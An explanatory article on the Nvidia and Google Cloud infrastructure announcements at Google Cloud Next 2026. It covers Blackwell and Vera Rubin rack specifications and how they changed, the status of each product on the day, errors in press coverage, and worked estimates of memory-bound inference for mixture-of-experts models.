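# The Nvidia and Google Cloud infrastructure expansion announced at Google Cloud Next 2026

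## AI chips, racks and Google Cloud's Nvidia machines before April 2026

Google Cloud is the part of Google that rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. Nvidia is the largest maker of the chips that train and run AI models. On 22 April 2026, at the Google Cloud Next conference in Las Vegas, the two companies announced several products that put new Nvidia hardware and software into Google's cloud. In its blog post for the event, Nvidia named four main ones: A5X, a machine with Nvidia's upcoming Vera Rubin chips; Google's Gemini models on Nvidia chips in customers' own data centres; rented machines that shield data even from the people who operate them; and Nvidia's language models and training tools on Google's platform for AI agents. Google Cloud had already introduced a range of Nvidia machines over the previous year or so.

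### What a GPU does for a language model

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. A computer stores a language model as a very large set of numbers arranged in grids, or matrices, and runs it mostly by multiplying those matrices. The online guide *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) describes an AI GPU as essentially a set of cores that specialise in matrix multiplication, with a block of fast memory beside them.

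The numbers in the matrices are the model's parameters, which are set during training. The GPUs run a batch of text through the model, compare its prediction of each next piece of text with the real one, calculate how to change every parameter to reduce the error, and update the parameters. For the largest models, thousands of GPUs repeat this with new text for weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model to produce output. The model processes text as tokens, units about as long as a short word or part of one. It normally produces them one at a time, with a new pass through its parameters for each.

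Memory speed matters as much here as calculating speed. According to Google Cloud, Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU, gives Google's customers 180 GB of memory and can read 8,000 GB a second. Reading the whole memory once therefore takes about 22 milliseconds. If a model filled that memory and the chip served a single user, the user would get at most about 45 tokens a second, however fast the cores were. Operators get around this limit by serving many users in the same pass, so the cost per token depends heavily on how many requests a machine can handle at once.

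A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, wrote in *Expanding our NVIDIA partnership* (2025) that models are moving from billions of parameters to trillions. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 GB. Storing the parameters alone requires twelve B200s, and training needs several times more, because the chips must also store the corrections to each parameter.

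So engineers split the model, and the pieces then have to exchange data. One method gives each GPU a slice of every matrix. Each GPU computes part of the result, and they must all swap and add up their parts before the next layer can start. A model with dozens of layers needs dozens of these exchanges for every token. Kim and Vu (2025), in *The G4 VM is GA*, write that the speed of this communication can be a bottleneck when several GPUs serve one model.

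Mixture-of-experts models, a design common among the largest models, add another kind of traffic. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces calculation, but the experts sit on different GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to the right chips and back. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), a study of training these models on Nvidia racks, cites earlier work in which these layers took up more than half of the running time. The researchers wrote software that overlaps the data exchange with the calculation, so the chips spend less time waiting for data. On 512 GPUs in the training system of Cursor, a maker of coding tools, it raised throughput per GPU by 41% over the previous software.

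### One rack, then many

Two kinds of network carry this traffic. A scale-up network joins a limited number of GPUs, inside one server or one rack, at very high speed. A scale-out network joins those groups into a cluster. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) estimates that scale-up networks have about ten times the bandwidth of scale-out networks. Speed is also more uniform within a scale-up group because every pair of GPUs has the same direct path, while speed on a scale-out network varies with the route and other traffic.

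Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 is a good example of the first kind. It is a liquid-cooled rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, an improved version of Blackwell. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), the rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs, and nine switch trays, which hold 18 switch chips in total. Each GPU has 18 ports for NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, with one port linked to each switch chip, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. NVLink gives each GPU 1,800 GB a second of bandwidth, counting both directions, for a total of about 130,000 GB a second across the rack.

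Data bound for another rack leaves through network cards in the trays and crosses the data centre's own network. According to Google Cloud, the four GPUs in each tray of its version of this rack share 3,200 gigabits a second for this traffic. That is 100 GB a second per GPU, about a ninth of the 900 GB a second that NVLink carries in one direction. In the earlier GB200 rack, the network was half as fast, so it had an eighteenth of NVLink's bandwidth. Programmers therefore try to keep the most frequent exchanges inside the rack and send only the rarer ones between racks.

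The number of GPUs in the fast group therefore matters, and in Nvidia's standard servers it is eight. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster of such servers, in which any group of more than eight GPUs has to use the slower network, and warns against comparing its results directly with those from an NVL72 rack. The trillion-parameter model above shows why, since it needs twelve B200s, which is too many for an eight-GPU server but only a small part of a rack.

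### What Google Cloud rents out

A cloud provider charges customers to use machines in its data centres. Each rented machine is called an instance, and Google Cloud distinguishes two types. A virtual machine (VM) runs on a hypervisor, software that sits between the customer's programs and the hardware and lets the provider divide one server among several customers. A bare-metal instance has no hypervisor and gives the customer a dedicated physical server, which Google Cloud still houses and manages.

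Google Cloud usually releases new products in two public stages, preview and general availability. In preview, customers can test a product that may lack features, and Google Cloud doesn't promise a level of service or technical support. Previews are meant for test environments unless Google Cloud says otherwise, and it says they last about six months on average. A generally available product is open to all customers, ready for production use and covered by a service guarantee where one applies.

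When the A4 machine reached general availability in March 2025, it was offered in only one zone, in Iowa. Customers still had to request capacity or use "Spot" machines, spare ones that Google can reclaim, according to Google Cloud's *Compute Engine release notes*.

Google Cloud sells its AI machines as part of a portfolio called AI Hypercomputer. According to Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer overview*, the portfolio includes chips, networks, storage, the software that runs on them, and several ways of paying for capacity. *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026) says that Google's own Gemini models run on the same infrastructure. The chips include Nvidia's GPUs and Google's own tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for large matrix calculations, uses for its own services and rents to others. Nvidia therefore both supplies Google Cloud and competes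 with it.

### From A4 to A4X Max and G4

By early 2026 Google Cloud offered four machine types with Blackwell or Blackwell Ultra chips. The table follows Google Cloud's own descriptions of them.

| Machine | Nvidia hardware | Unit of sale | GPUs joined by NVLink | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4 | HGX B200 | VM with 8 GPUs | 8 | Training, adapting and serving many kinds of model |
| A4X | GB200 NVL72 | VM with 4 GPUs; 18 make up a rack | 72 | Training and serving very large models |
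| A4X Max | GB300 NVL72 | Bare-metal instance with 4 GPUs; 18 make up a rack | 72 | The same, with emphasis on the largest reasoning models |
| G4 | RTX PRO 6000 | VM with anything from 1/8 of a GPU to 8 GPUs | None | Graphics, simulation, video, virtual desktops, smaller AI models |

A4 came first and became generally available on 17 March 2025. It is a conventional server with eight B200 GPUs on an Nvidia HGX board. In *Google Cloud at GTC*, Mehta and Kim (2025) recommended it to customers who wanted to move easily from older GPU machines. They also announced that A4X, Google's first machine to use the 72-GPU rack, was in preview.

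The individual GPUs in A4 and A4X perform similarly. Mehta and Kim give 72 petaflops for the eight GPUs of an A4 and 720 for the 72 GPUs of an A4X rack, or nine and ten petaflops per GPU (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). A4X's advantage is the link among its 72 GPUs. Mehta and Kim cite a record speed of 860,000 tokens a second from a full rack, but this is a poor test of the link because the model used, Llama 2 70B, fits easily on a single GPU. At one byte per parameter, its 70 billion parameters take up 70 GB.

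Google first showed its GB200 racks in October 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google launches A4X VMs powered by Nvidia GB200 NVL72*. A month later, reports emerged that Nvidia had redesigned the 72-GPU rack because of overheating. Google Cloud dates the general availability of A4X, the virtual machines that run on these racks, to 10 September 2025, again in a single Iowa zone. The eleven months from first showing to general availability are a useful benchmark for later racks.

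A4X Max followed on 28 October 2025, with the same 72-GPU layout but Blackwell Ultra chips. Lohmeyer claimed that it had 1.5 times the memory of A4X, 1.5 times the speed in four-bit arithmetic (a low-precision format that suits inference) and twice the network bandwidth, and that clusters could be twice as large. Lohmeyer put A4X Max clusters at tens of thousands of GPUs, the same loose figure that Mehta and Kim had already given for Blackwell clusters.

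The specifications confirm the three ratios, but Google Cloud expects the new chips to perform only 20 to 40% better than the old ones at large-scale inference in four-bit arithmetic. A likely reason is that the new chips have more memory but still read it at 8,000 GB a second, the same speed as the old ones, and memory speed often limits inference.

The release stage of A4X Max is less clear. Lohmeyer described it as "now shipping in production" near the top of his post, but at the end invited customers to contact a sales representative about "the A4X Max preview". Both could be true if Google was delivering machines to selected customers before it opened sales to everyone. The Compute Engine release notes for January 2025 to July 2026 record general availability for A4, A4X and G4, but not for A4X Max. It was nonetheless in use by April 2026, when Nvidia reported that OpenAI was running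 part of ChatGPT's inference on it. Nvidia's post calls these machines VMs, but Google Cloud offers A4X Max only as bare metal.

G4 serves a different market. Its RTX PRO 6000 GPU has 96 GB of memory, about half as much as a B200, and reads it at a fifth of the speed. It also lacks NVLink, so the GPUs in a G4 exchange data over PCIe, the ordinary connection inside a server. Google built a more direct path over PCIe to partly compensate. Kim and Vu report that when several G4 GPUs share a model, throughput is up to 168% higher than on standard offerings without this path. That is a vendor's best case, but it shows how much exchanging data can slow the chips. Many models don't need this exchange because they fit on one GPU. For example, a model of 100 billion parameters takes up about 50 GB in four-bit form, which fits on one G4 GPU.

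G4 became generally available on 20 October 2025, at first in units of one, two, four or eight GPUs. The following March, Lohmeyer (2026) announced a preview of fractional GPUs in *Google Cloud and NVIDIA expand AI innovation across industries at GTC 2026*. Half a GPU was meant for jobs such as language-model inference, a quarter for video conversion and mid-range design work, and an eighth, with 12 GB of memory, for remote desktops and other light uses. The fractions became generally available on 22 April 2026, the day of the joint announcement in Las Vegas. Lohmeyer also wrote in the March post that Google Cloud planned to offer racks of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, in the second half of 2026.

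## What the two companies announced on 22 April 2026

Google Cloud Next is Google Cloud's yearly conference for presenting new products to customers and partners. More than 32,000 people attended in 2026. *260 things we announced at Google Cloud Next '26*, by Kennedy and Ulander (2026) of Google Cloud's marketing staff, lists everything the company announced there. Only five of the 260 entries name Nvidia. They cover A5X, Blackwell GPUs for customers' own data centres, confidential G4 machines, G4's GPU on the Cloud Run service, and a group of start-ups that use Nvidia chips on Google Cloud.

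The main accounts of the announcement are two blog posts published on 22 April. Ian Buck, the vice president in charge of Nvidia's business with the largest cloud companies, wrote Nvidia's. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, wrote Google's with Lohmeyer.

### How the two posts differ

Buck wrote only about the partnership and didn't mention Google's TPUs, which were the main subject of Vahdat and Lohmeyer's post. A list of ten new products near the top of their post starts with two TPUs, one for training and one for inference, followed by A5X, the only Nvidia product on the list. Their section on A5X is three short paragraphs long and opens with the remark that "one size doesn't fit all". The new TPUs weren't on sale either, but Google promised them to cloud customers "soon".

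In their posts, both companies gave the maximum size of an A5X cluster as 80,000 GPUs at one site and 960,000 across several. Only Nvidia claimed that the new racks produce tokens for as little as a tenth of the previous cost and up to ten times as many per megawatt. Vahdat and Lohmeyer gave no speed or cost figure for A5X, although they gave several for the TPUs, such as 80% better performance per dollar for the inference chip.

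Vahdat and Lohmeyer also left out the confidential machines, Nvidia's Nemotron language models, and Gemini in customers' data centres. Sambi (2026), the head of Google Distributed Cloud, covered Gemini in customers' data centres in a separate Google post, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*. Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google Cloud that runs at the customer's own site.

Google gave Nvidia little space in its shorter summaries too. The third item in Google's *7 highlights from Google Cloud Next '26* (2026) is about the new TPUs, with one sentence on Vera Rubin. *Google Cloud Next '26* (2026), an article in the trade publication Virtualization Review, covers the TPUs and Google's new network at length without mentioning Nvidia.

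### What customers could use that day

The table lists the Nvidia-related products the two companies presented and the status of each on 22 April. The "agent platform" is Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google Cloud's service for building and running AI agents, which Google called Vertex AI until that day.

| Product | Status on 22 April 2026 | Presented by |
|---|---|---|
| A5X, a bare-metal machine with Vera Rubin chips | Not available; promised for "later this year" | Nvidia; Vahdat and Lohmeyer |
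| Gemini Flash models on Blackwell chips at the customer's site | Preview | Nvidia; Sambi |
| Blackwell GPUs for Google Distributed Cloud | Supported; no release stage given | Sambi; Kennedy and Ulander |
| Confidential G4 virtual machines | Preview | Nvidia; Kennedy and Ulander |
| Fractional G4 virtual machines | Generally available from that day | Nvidia; Google Cloud's Compute Engine release notes |
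| RTX PRO 6000 GPUs on Cloud Run | Supported; no release stage given | Kennedy and Ulander |
| Nemotron 3 Super, a language model, on the agent platform | Available since March | Nvidia; Lohmeyer |
| Managed reinforcement learning service on the agent platform | New; no release stage given | Nvidia; Vahdat and Lohmeyer |
| Omniverse and Isaac Sim, simulation software | Available since October 2025 | Nvidia |
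| Cosmos Reason 2, a model for robots and video analysis | Available; no starting date given | Nvidia |
| Engineering software from Cadence and Siemens | Available; no starting date given | Nvidia |

None of Buck's four main items was clearly both new and on general sale that day. The fractional G4 machines did go on general sale, but Buck mentioned them only in a list of Google's Blackwell machines.

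The Cloud Run item doesn't appear in Buck's post. Cloud Run is a Google service that lets customers run programs without setting up or managing a server. Kennedy and Ulander say that with G4's GPU, it can serve models of more than 70 billion parameters and shut the GPU down when nobody is using it.

### A5X as a promise

Vahdat and Lohmeyer wrote that Google would be "among the first" to offer Vera Rubin machines when Nvidia's platform became available "later this year", but Buck gave no date.

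Lohmeyer had already given much the same date in March. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from GTC, Nvidia's conference that month, that Nvidia expected to ship Vera Rubin in the second half of the year through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. In April, the two companies added the name A5X, the bare-metal format, the network and the maximum cluster sizes. Vahdat and Lohmeyer also wrote that A5X "will implement" ideas from Falcon, an open-source set of rules for moving data reliably across a network, which Google is developing further with Nvidia.

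Some of Nvidia's wording makes A5X sound closer to release than it was. Buck wrote in the present tense that the Vera Rubin racks "deliver" their efficiency gains, and said only in the next paragraph that A5X "will use" Nvidia's new network cards. The summary above his post begins "Companies can build AI factories with" A5X ("AI factory" is Nvidia's term for a data centre built for AI). Two days later, Kennedy and Ulander were more careful and wrote that Vera Rubin "will" power A5X once it is available.

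The figure of "up to 960,000" GPUs is the most that Google's network is meant to connect, not the number that Google had bought or installed, or that any customer had asked for. A cloud company can build a network with room for far more chips than it ever connects.

Neither post includes a price for A5X, the number of chips Google had ordered, a list of sites or the number of data centres that would form a multisite cluster. Companies often leave out the price of hardware that is months from release, and Google did publish some prices that week, such as $0.06 per gigabyte a month for a new tier of AI storage. But without a price for A5X, customers couldn't tell how much of the claimed tenfold saving would reach them, since a lower cost of producing tokens could instead raise Google's or Nvidia's margins.

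### Errors in the press coverage

Several reports omitted these distinctions. The trade article *Google NVIDIA Extend AI Partnership With Massive Infrastructure Expansion* calls the announcement the "debut" of A5X and reports that Google Cloud "can now scale clusters to 80,000 GPUs at a single site", although Google Cloud had no Vera Rubin machines on offer and so could not do this. The article also omits Nvidia's "up to" when it reports the tenfold gains.

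StorageReview's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Expand AI Hypercomputer Platform at Next 2026* (2026) describes A5X in the present tense and gives no release date, which wrongly implies that it was already available. The article also describes the confidential G4 machines as still "coming", although customers could already try them in preview. The headline of Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin Lands Inside Google's Virtual Machine* wrongly implies that A5X is a virtual machine, when it is bare metal.

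None of these three articles mentions an order for 960,000 GPUs, but a reader who thinks A5X is on sale could easily assume the chips exist.

The analyst Zeus Kerravala got both points right in SiliconANGLE's *From GPUs to AI factories* (2026), where he called A5X "upcoming" and wrote that Google's network "will enable" the larger clusters. He also wrote that Google had already deployed well over a million Nvidia GPUs, but gave no source. That number refers to installed chips, all older than Vera Rubin, so it is separate from the 960,000.

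Kerravala concluded from Google's existing fleet that new generations would reach customers quickly and that there "should be plenty of capacity". There is some reason to doubt this, because A4X arrived slowly and started in a single zone.

### How new the other main items were

Buck wrote that customers could now bring "Google's frontier models" to wherever their most sensitive data is. Sambi described a narrower offering, a preview of the latest Gemini Flash models, the faster and cheaper line of the Gemini family, for customers whose installations stay connected to Google. Google already supported Gemini for "air-gapped" customers, whose installations have no outside connection. Nvidia had also told customers in an earlier post about Google Distributed Cloud that they could run Gemini on Blackwell chips at their own sites.

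The confidential G4 machines, which protect a customer's data while a GPU is processing it, are more plausibly new. Buck called them the first such offering with Blackwell GPUs in any cloud. Kennedy and Ulander described the preview as global. A version with one GPU became generally available on 7 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *release notes* for confidential computing.

Nemotron 3 Super was in Google's catalogue before the conference. Lohmeyer had announced it in March as available for "immediate access". The main change for customers in April was the name of the platform, which was previously called Vertex AI.

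Renaming also explains why StorageReview mistakenly thought Google's "Managed Training Clusters" were new. They are the former Vertex AI Training Clusters, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and Lohmeyer had described improvements to them in March. StorageReview misread Buck's statement that the clusters had gained a new interface for reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results.

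The reinforcement learning interface was new, but it's unclear who could use it. Neither post gives its release stage, and the release notes don't list it among the changes for 22 April. Google describes that list as incomplete, so the interface may still have been available. Buck's post presents it as a way to train open models, while Vahdat and Lohmeyer's post presents it as a way to adapt Gemini to a company's own needs.

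### Industrial and robotics software

Nvidia uses the term "physical AI" for systems that control robots and other machines or interpret camera footage. Buck's post has a section on these products, but they don't appear in Google's infrastructure post or among the 260 announcements.

Omniverse is a set of software libraries for building digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real factories or products. Isaac Sim is an open-source robot simulator built on Omniverse. Engineers use it to train a robot's control software and test it in a simulated building before trying it on a real machine, where mistakes take more time and money.

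Kumar had already announced both products for Google Cloud in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Accelerate Enterprise AI and Industrial Digitalization* in October 2025, on the day G4 went on general sale. Customers get them from Google Cloud Marketplace, Google's online shop for other companies' software, as disk images with the software installed. They can run these on a G4 machine, whose GPU has circuits designed for tracing rays of light through a scene. Kumar named two early users of G4: the advertising group WPP, which uses it with Omniverse to produce photorealistic 3D settings for advertisements, and the engineering software company Altair, which uses it to simulate fluid flow.

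Cosmos Reason 2 is an Nvidia model that interprets scenes in the physical world. Nvidia packages it with the software needed to serve it, and customers can run the package on the agent platform or on Google Kubernetes Engine, which manages programs across many machines. Buck wrote that the model can be used to sort and label data, plan a robot's actions, and analyse video. He also wrote, without citing a test, that it lets robots "see, reason and act in the physical world like humans".

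Cadence and Siemens make software that engineers use to design products such as chips, vehicles and heavy machinery. Buck wrote that their software was "now available" on Google Cloud with Nvidia hardware, but he didn't name the individual programs.

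## The Vera Rubin rack inside an A5X machine

A5X, the main hardware item in the April announcement, is built around the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that Nvidia designed. The rack holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system and ordinary programs. Nvidia joins each CPU to two GPUs in a unit it calls a superchip.

### 72 packages or 144 dies

A Rubin GPU contains two pieces of silicon, called dies. Nvidia says each is about as big as chip-making equipment can print in one piece, so the company puts two in one package and joins them with a fast link.

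When Nvidia first presented the rack in March 2025, it used the name NVL144, for the 144 GPU dies. By January 2026 it had switched to NVL72, for the 72 GPU packages. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, explained in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) that the company wanted to be consistent with Blackwell, whose GPUs also have two dies each.

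The NVL144 and NVL72 are the same rack under different names. Wccftech reported 3.6 exaflops of four-bit arithmetic for the NVL144 in 2025 (an exaflop is a thousand petaflops), and Nvidia now gives the same figure for the NVL72. The old name was misleading. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025) called the NVL144 "far larger" than the Blackwell racks, although all of them have 72 packages.

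The choice of unit also affects how many racks the headline claim about A5X implies. At 72 GPUs per rack, 80,000 GPUs would fill about 1,100 racks and 960,000 would fill about 13,300. If the two companies were counting dies, both rack counts would be half as large. They published the claim after Nvidia had gone back to counting packages, so the higher counts are almost certainly right.

### The specifications, and how they changed

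Nvidia lowered two of the rack's main figures after the April announcement. The table compares the January 2026 launch figures and those on Nvidia's current product page with figures for the two Blackwell racks. Bandwidths for NVLink, the CPU link and the outside network count both directions. The Blackwell network figures are for Google's versions of the racks.

| | GB200 NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 at launch | Vera Rubin NVL72 now |
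|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per GPU | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Four-bit arithmetic per GPU, dense | 10 petaflops | 15 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
| NVLink per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s |
| NVLink across the rack | 130 TB/s | 130 TB/s | 260 TB/s | 216 TB/s |
| CPUs | 36 Grace | 36 Grace | 36 Vera | 36 Vera |
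| Link between each CPU and its two GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Outside network per GPU | 0.1 TB/s | 0.2 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s |

In July 2026, Nvidia was still publishing 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) traces the change to edits Nvidia made to its product pages in September. On 29 October, Nvidia told Wccftech that the earlier numbers were "preliminary architectural targets" and that the final ones are what the system sustains in volume production. It added that outside benchmarks of the rack had already run at the lower memory speed.

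The cuts are 13% for memory and 17% for NVLink. A5X uses the same racks, so the lower figures presumably apply to it too, and a customer who used Nvidia's published numbers to plan capacity in April would have overestimated it.

**Memory.** Each GPU has 288 GB of HBM4, a type of fast memory, in eight stacks beside the processor dies. GPUs in the GB300 rack have the same capacity, so the new memory is faster but not larger. HBM4 doubles the number of data connections per stack to 2,048. At about 9.4 gigabits a second per connection, the GPU can read 19.2 TB a second across all eight stacks, 2.4 times as much as either Blackwell GPU.

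Nvidia advertises 50 petaflops per GPU for inference and says this is five times the figure for GB200, a comparison Tom's Hardware repeated. A footnote on Nvidia's product page marks the 50 petaflops as "sparse", meaning it depends on the chip skipping part of the work. The dense figure, with no skipping, is 35 petaflops.

Data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis show that the Blackwell figure of 10 petaflops is a dense one. Blackwell has 160 cores that each do 16,384 four-bit multiplications and as many additions per clock cycle, at 1.9 billion cycles a second, which comes to 10 petaflops. Rubin has 224 cores that each do twice as much per cycle, at 2.38 billion cycles a second, which comes to 35 petaflops. The like-for-like gain is therefore 3.5 times over GB200 and about 2.3 times over GB300.

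The Vera CPU has 88 Nvidia-designed cores and up to 1.5 TB of memory. It prepares data, schedules work for the GPUs and runs the ordinary programs that AI agents use. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) reports that Nvidia showed Vera running agent workloads at 1.9 times the speed of rival CPUs. DeepInfra, a cloud company with early access to Nvidia's hardware, designed its own test and found Vera up to 2.2 times as fast at coordinating agents.

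The GPUs can also use the CPU's memory when their own is full. This is much slower, since Vera reads its memory at 1.2 TB a second, a sixteenth of the speed at which one Rubin GPU reads its own. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a comparison based on the launch figures, the link between CPU and GPU is twice as fast as in GB300, and the rack has three times as much CPU memory.

**Networks.** NVLink 6, the sixth generation of Nvidia's interconnect, carries traffic inside the rack. Traffic leaving the rack goes through Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network cards, which plug into Google's own network. The outside network is the only entry in the table whose figure Nvidia raised after launch. NVLink is now a little under seven times as fast as the outside network, compared with nine times in GB300, so the relative drop in speed when data leaves the rack is smaller.

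The rack's cooling water can enter at 45°C. That is hotter than the outside air in most places, so an operator can cool the water with outdoor radiators and fans instead of refrigeration machines. Nvidia claims this design saves a new data centre millions of gallons of water a year per megawatt. The trays that hold the processors have no fans, hoses or internal cables, and Nvidia says workers can assemble one in a minute, compared with hours before.

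The power supplies store energy to even out sudden changes in demand, which are common because thousands of GPUs often start and stop calculating together. Nvidia says this reduces the shortest peaks, which last about 50 milliseconds, by roughly 20% compared with its previous method.

### Why memory speed limits token generation

A GPU has to read a model's parameters, also called weights, from memory for every token, which is why a full B200 can give a single user at most about 45 tokens a second. In a mixture-of-experts model it reads only the weights that the token uses, so the general form of the limit is:

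**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token**

A hypothetical mixture-of-experts model has 288 billion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At half a byte (four bits) per weight, the model occupies 144 GB and each token requires reading 16 GB. A Rubin GPU can read 19,200 GB a second, which allows at most 1,200 tokens a second. At the 22 TB/s that Nvidia first announced, the limit would have been 1,375 tokens a second. The limit for either Blackwell GPU is 500.

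At 1,200 tokens a second, with one multiplication and one addition for each weight, the GPU does about 77 trillion operations a second. That is 0.2% of its dense four-bit rate, so faster arithmetic would not speed up this user's output. Real speeds are lower than the memory-bandwidth limit because no program uses the full bandwidth all the time, though some systems exceed the limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them all in one pass.

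Batching, or serving many users in the same pass, helps mixture-of-experts models less than models in which every token uses the same weights when batches are small, because the GPU must read every expert that any user in the batch needs. The table shows the limits for the example model on one Rubin GPU, assuming each token goes to a random ninth of the experts.

| Requests in the batch | Weights read per pass | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
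|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 GB | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 10 | about 100 GB | about 190 | about 1,900 |
| 64 | 144 GB | about 130 | about 8,500 |
| 256 | 144 GB | about 130 | about 34,000 |

Ten requests processed together produce only 60% more tokens per second than one, so each user waits about six times as long. Beyond a few dozen requests, the GPU is already reading the whole model on every pass, so each additional request adds almost no time. This is why a provider can sell the same model at a high price for fast answers and a low price for slow ones.

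The table leaves out the context. For each request, the GPU stores intermediate results for the earlier text in a key-value cache, and it usually has to read them again for every new token. Requests can share these reads only where their text overlaps. If each request has 2 GB of context, 64 requests add 128 GB, and the GPU must read 272 GB per pass. The limit drops to about 70 tokens a second for each user and 4,500 in total. A batch of 256 would need 512 GB for context alone, which doesn't fit in the GPU's memory.

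AI agents make this worse because they work with long documents and long histories of their own actions. In its July post on the Rubin chip, Nvidia says such workloads spend more time generating tokens, the stage limited by the memory system. Nvidia addresses this with more bandwidth, but an operator can also spread the model over more GPUs so that each reads fewer weights.

### Mixture-of-experts models and the network inside the rack

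Suppose that each layer of the example model has 72 experts and sends each token to eight of them. An operator can then put one expert from every layer on each GPU in the rack. For simplicity, treat all of the weights as belonging to experts. One layer then works as follows:

1. The GPU that stores a request's context combines the newest token with the earlier text. The result is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers.
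2. A small matrix called the router gives every expert a score for this token, and the software picks the eight highest.
3. The GPU sends a copy of the vector to each of the eight GPUs that hold those experts.
4. Each of them runs the vector through its expert and sends the result back.
5. The first GPU adds up the eight results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores, and the next layer begins with a new choice of experts.

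All 72 GPUs do this at the same time for their own users. With 64 requests on each GPU, nearly every GPU has something to send to every other, a pattern engineers call all-to-all. Nobody can predict the routes, because they depend on the text and change at every layer, so a few fast paths are little use and each pair of GPUs needs a good connection. If too many tokens are routed to the same expert, its GPU finishes late and the others wait for it.

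In return, each GPU reads only 2 GB of weights per pass instead of 144 GB. It still reads 128 GB of context, so the total falls from 272 GB to 130 GB and the speed limit for each user rises from about 70 tokens a second to about 150. Each GPU produces more than twice as many tokens as when it held the whole model. Each read of an expert's weights also serves more tokens, because the expert now receives them from the whole rack, about 512 per pass instead of seven.

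The gain is real only if the exchange is fast. If the model has 60 layers and each vector has 8,000 two-byte numbers, each GPU sends about 16 MB per layer, including both its own vectors and the results it returns for other GPUs' users. NVLink carries 1.5 TB a second in one direction, so this takes 11 microseconds per layer, or 0.7 milliseconds for all 60. Reading the memory takes 6.8 milliseconds, so the exchange adds about 10%. Over the outside network, the same exchange would take 4.4 milliseconds and add about 65%.

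This estimate leaves out the fixed delay at the start of each transfer and the uneven load on the experts, which both slow the model down. It also omits software that speeds the model up by calculating and sending data at the same time. Even so, it explains why a rack of 72 GPUs suits these models better than nine separate eight-GPU servers, where eight ninths of the traffic would have to use the slower network.

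With NVLink 6, the exchange still takes time in every layer, and it takes 20% longer at the final NVLink speed than it would have at the speed Nvidia quoted in a July post about DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia overstated the improvement in that post when it said NVLink 6 "removes that constraint" and lets the rack behave as one accelerator.

### Inference features in the Rubin chip

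Nvidia described several smaller changes in its July post, most of which reduce the time that a GPU spends waiting.

Two of them apply directly to mixture-of-experts models. The first changes how the chip fetches an expert's weights. All the experts in a layer have the same shape but sit at different places in memory, and the chip's fetching hardware uses a short record of the shape and address. Until now, software had to edit that record in memory when it switched experts. On Rubin, it can keep one record and give the new address in the instruction itself. The saving per expert is small, but a model may have hundreds of experts in each layer.

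The second change, "counted writes", speeds up exchanges over NVLink. GPUs normally coordinate each transfer with extra messages that signal when all the data has arrived. Rubin makes it easier for the receiving GPU to track the data's arrival itself. This helps most when transfers are small and frequent, as they are when the GPUs generate tokens.

Other changes speed up attention, the step that compares a new token with the earlier text. The GPU calculates a score for each earlier token, converts the scores into shares that add up to one (called softmax), and uses the shares to mix information from those tokens. Rubin can compress the scores by keeping only two of every four, which shortens both later steps. Softmax gives low scores very small shares, so dropping the lower ones should usually do little harm. Nvidia calls the method safe, but its post contains no accuracy tests.

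Softmax also needs many exponentials, which the chip's matrix circuits don't calculate. Rubin calculates them four times as fast as Blackwell in 16-bit precision and twice as fast in 32-bit. The Blackwell Ultra GPUs in GB300 had already doubled Blackwell's speed in both, so Rubin is twice as fast as GB300 in 16-bit precision and no faster in 32-bit.

Two further changes affect nearly all models. Each number in the result of a matrix multiplication is a long sum, and Rubin's cores add up twice as many terms per step. This helps most when many GPUs share a model, because each GPU then calculates fewer sums, but each sum is just as long. Rubin also lets a small program on the GPU start as soon as the first pieces of its input are ready. Previously, it had to wait for a larger part of the preceding program to finish.

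Nvidia hasn't said how much each feature contributes, and the features help only if software uses them. None of the basic ratios in the specifications is close to ten, so the tenfold efficiency claim must depend heavily on the combined effect of these features, the larger gains in memory and arithmetic, and the choice of test.

### What bare metal means for the customer

Because A5X is bare metal, the customer's operating system controls the processors directly. Engineers can read the hardware's counters to find out why a job is slow, and they can install their own software for dividing up the machine.

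The gain in average speed is probably small, because cloud providers usually give virtual machines nearly direct access to their GPUs as well. Steadier timing may matter more, because every GPU in a large training job waits for the slowest one, so a brief interruption on one server can hold up thousands of chips.

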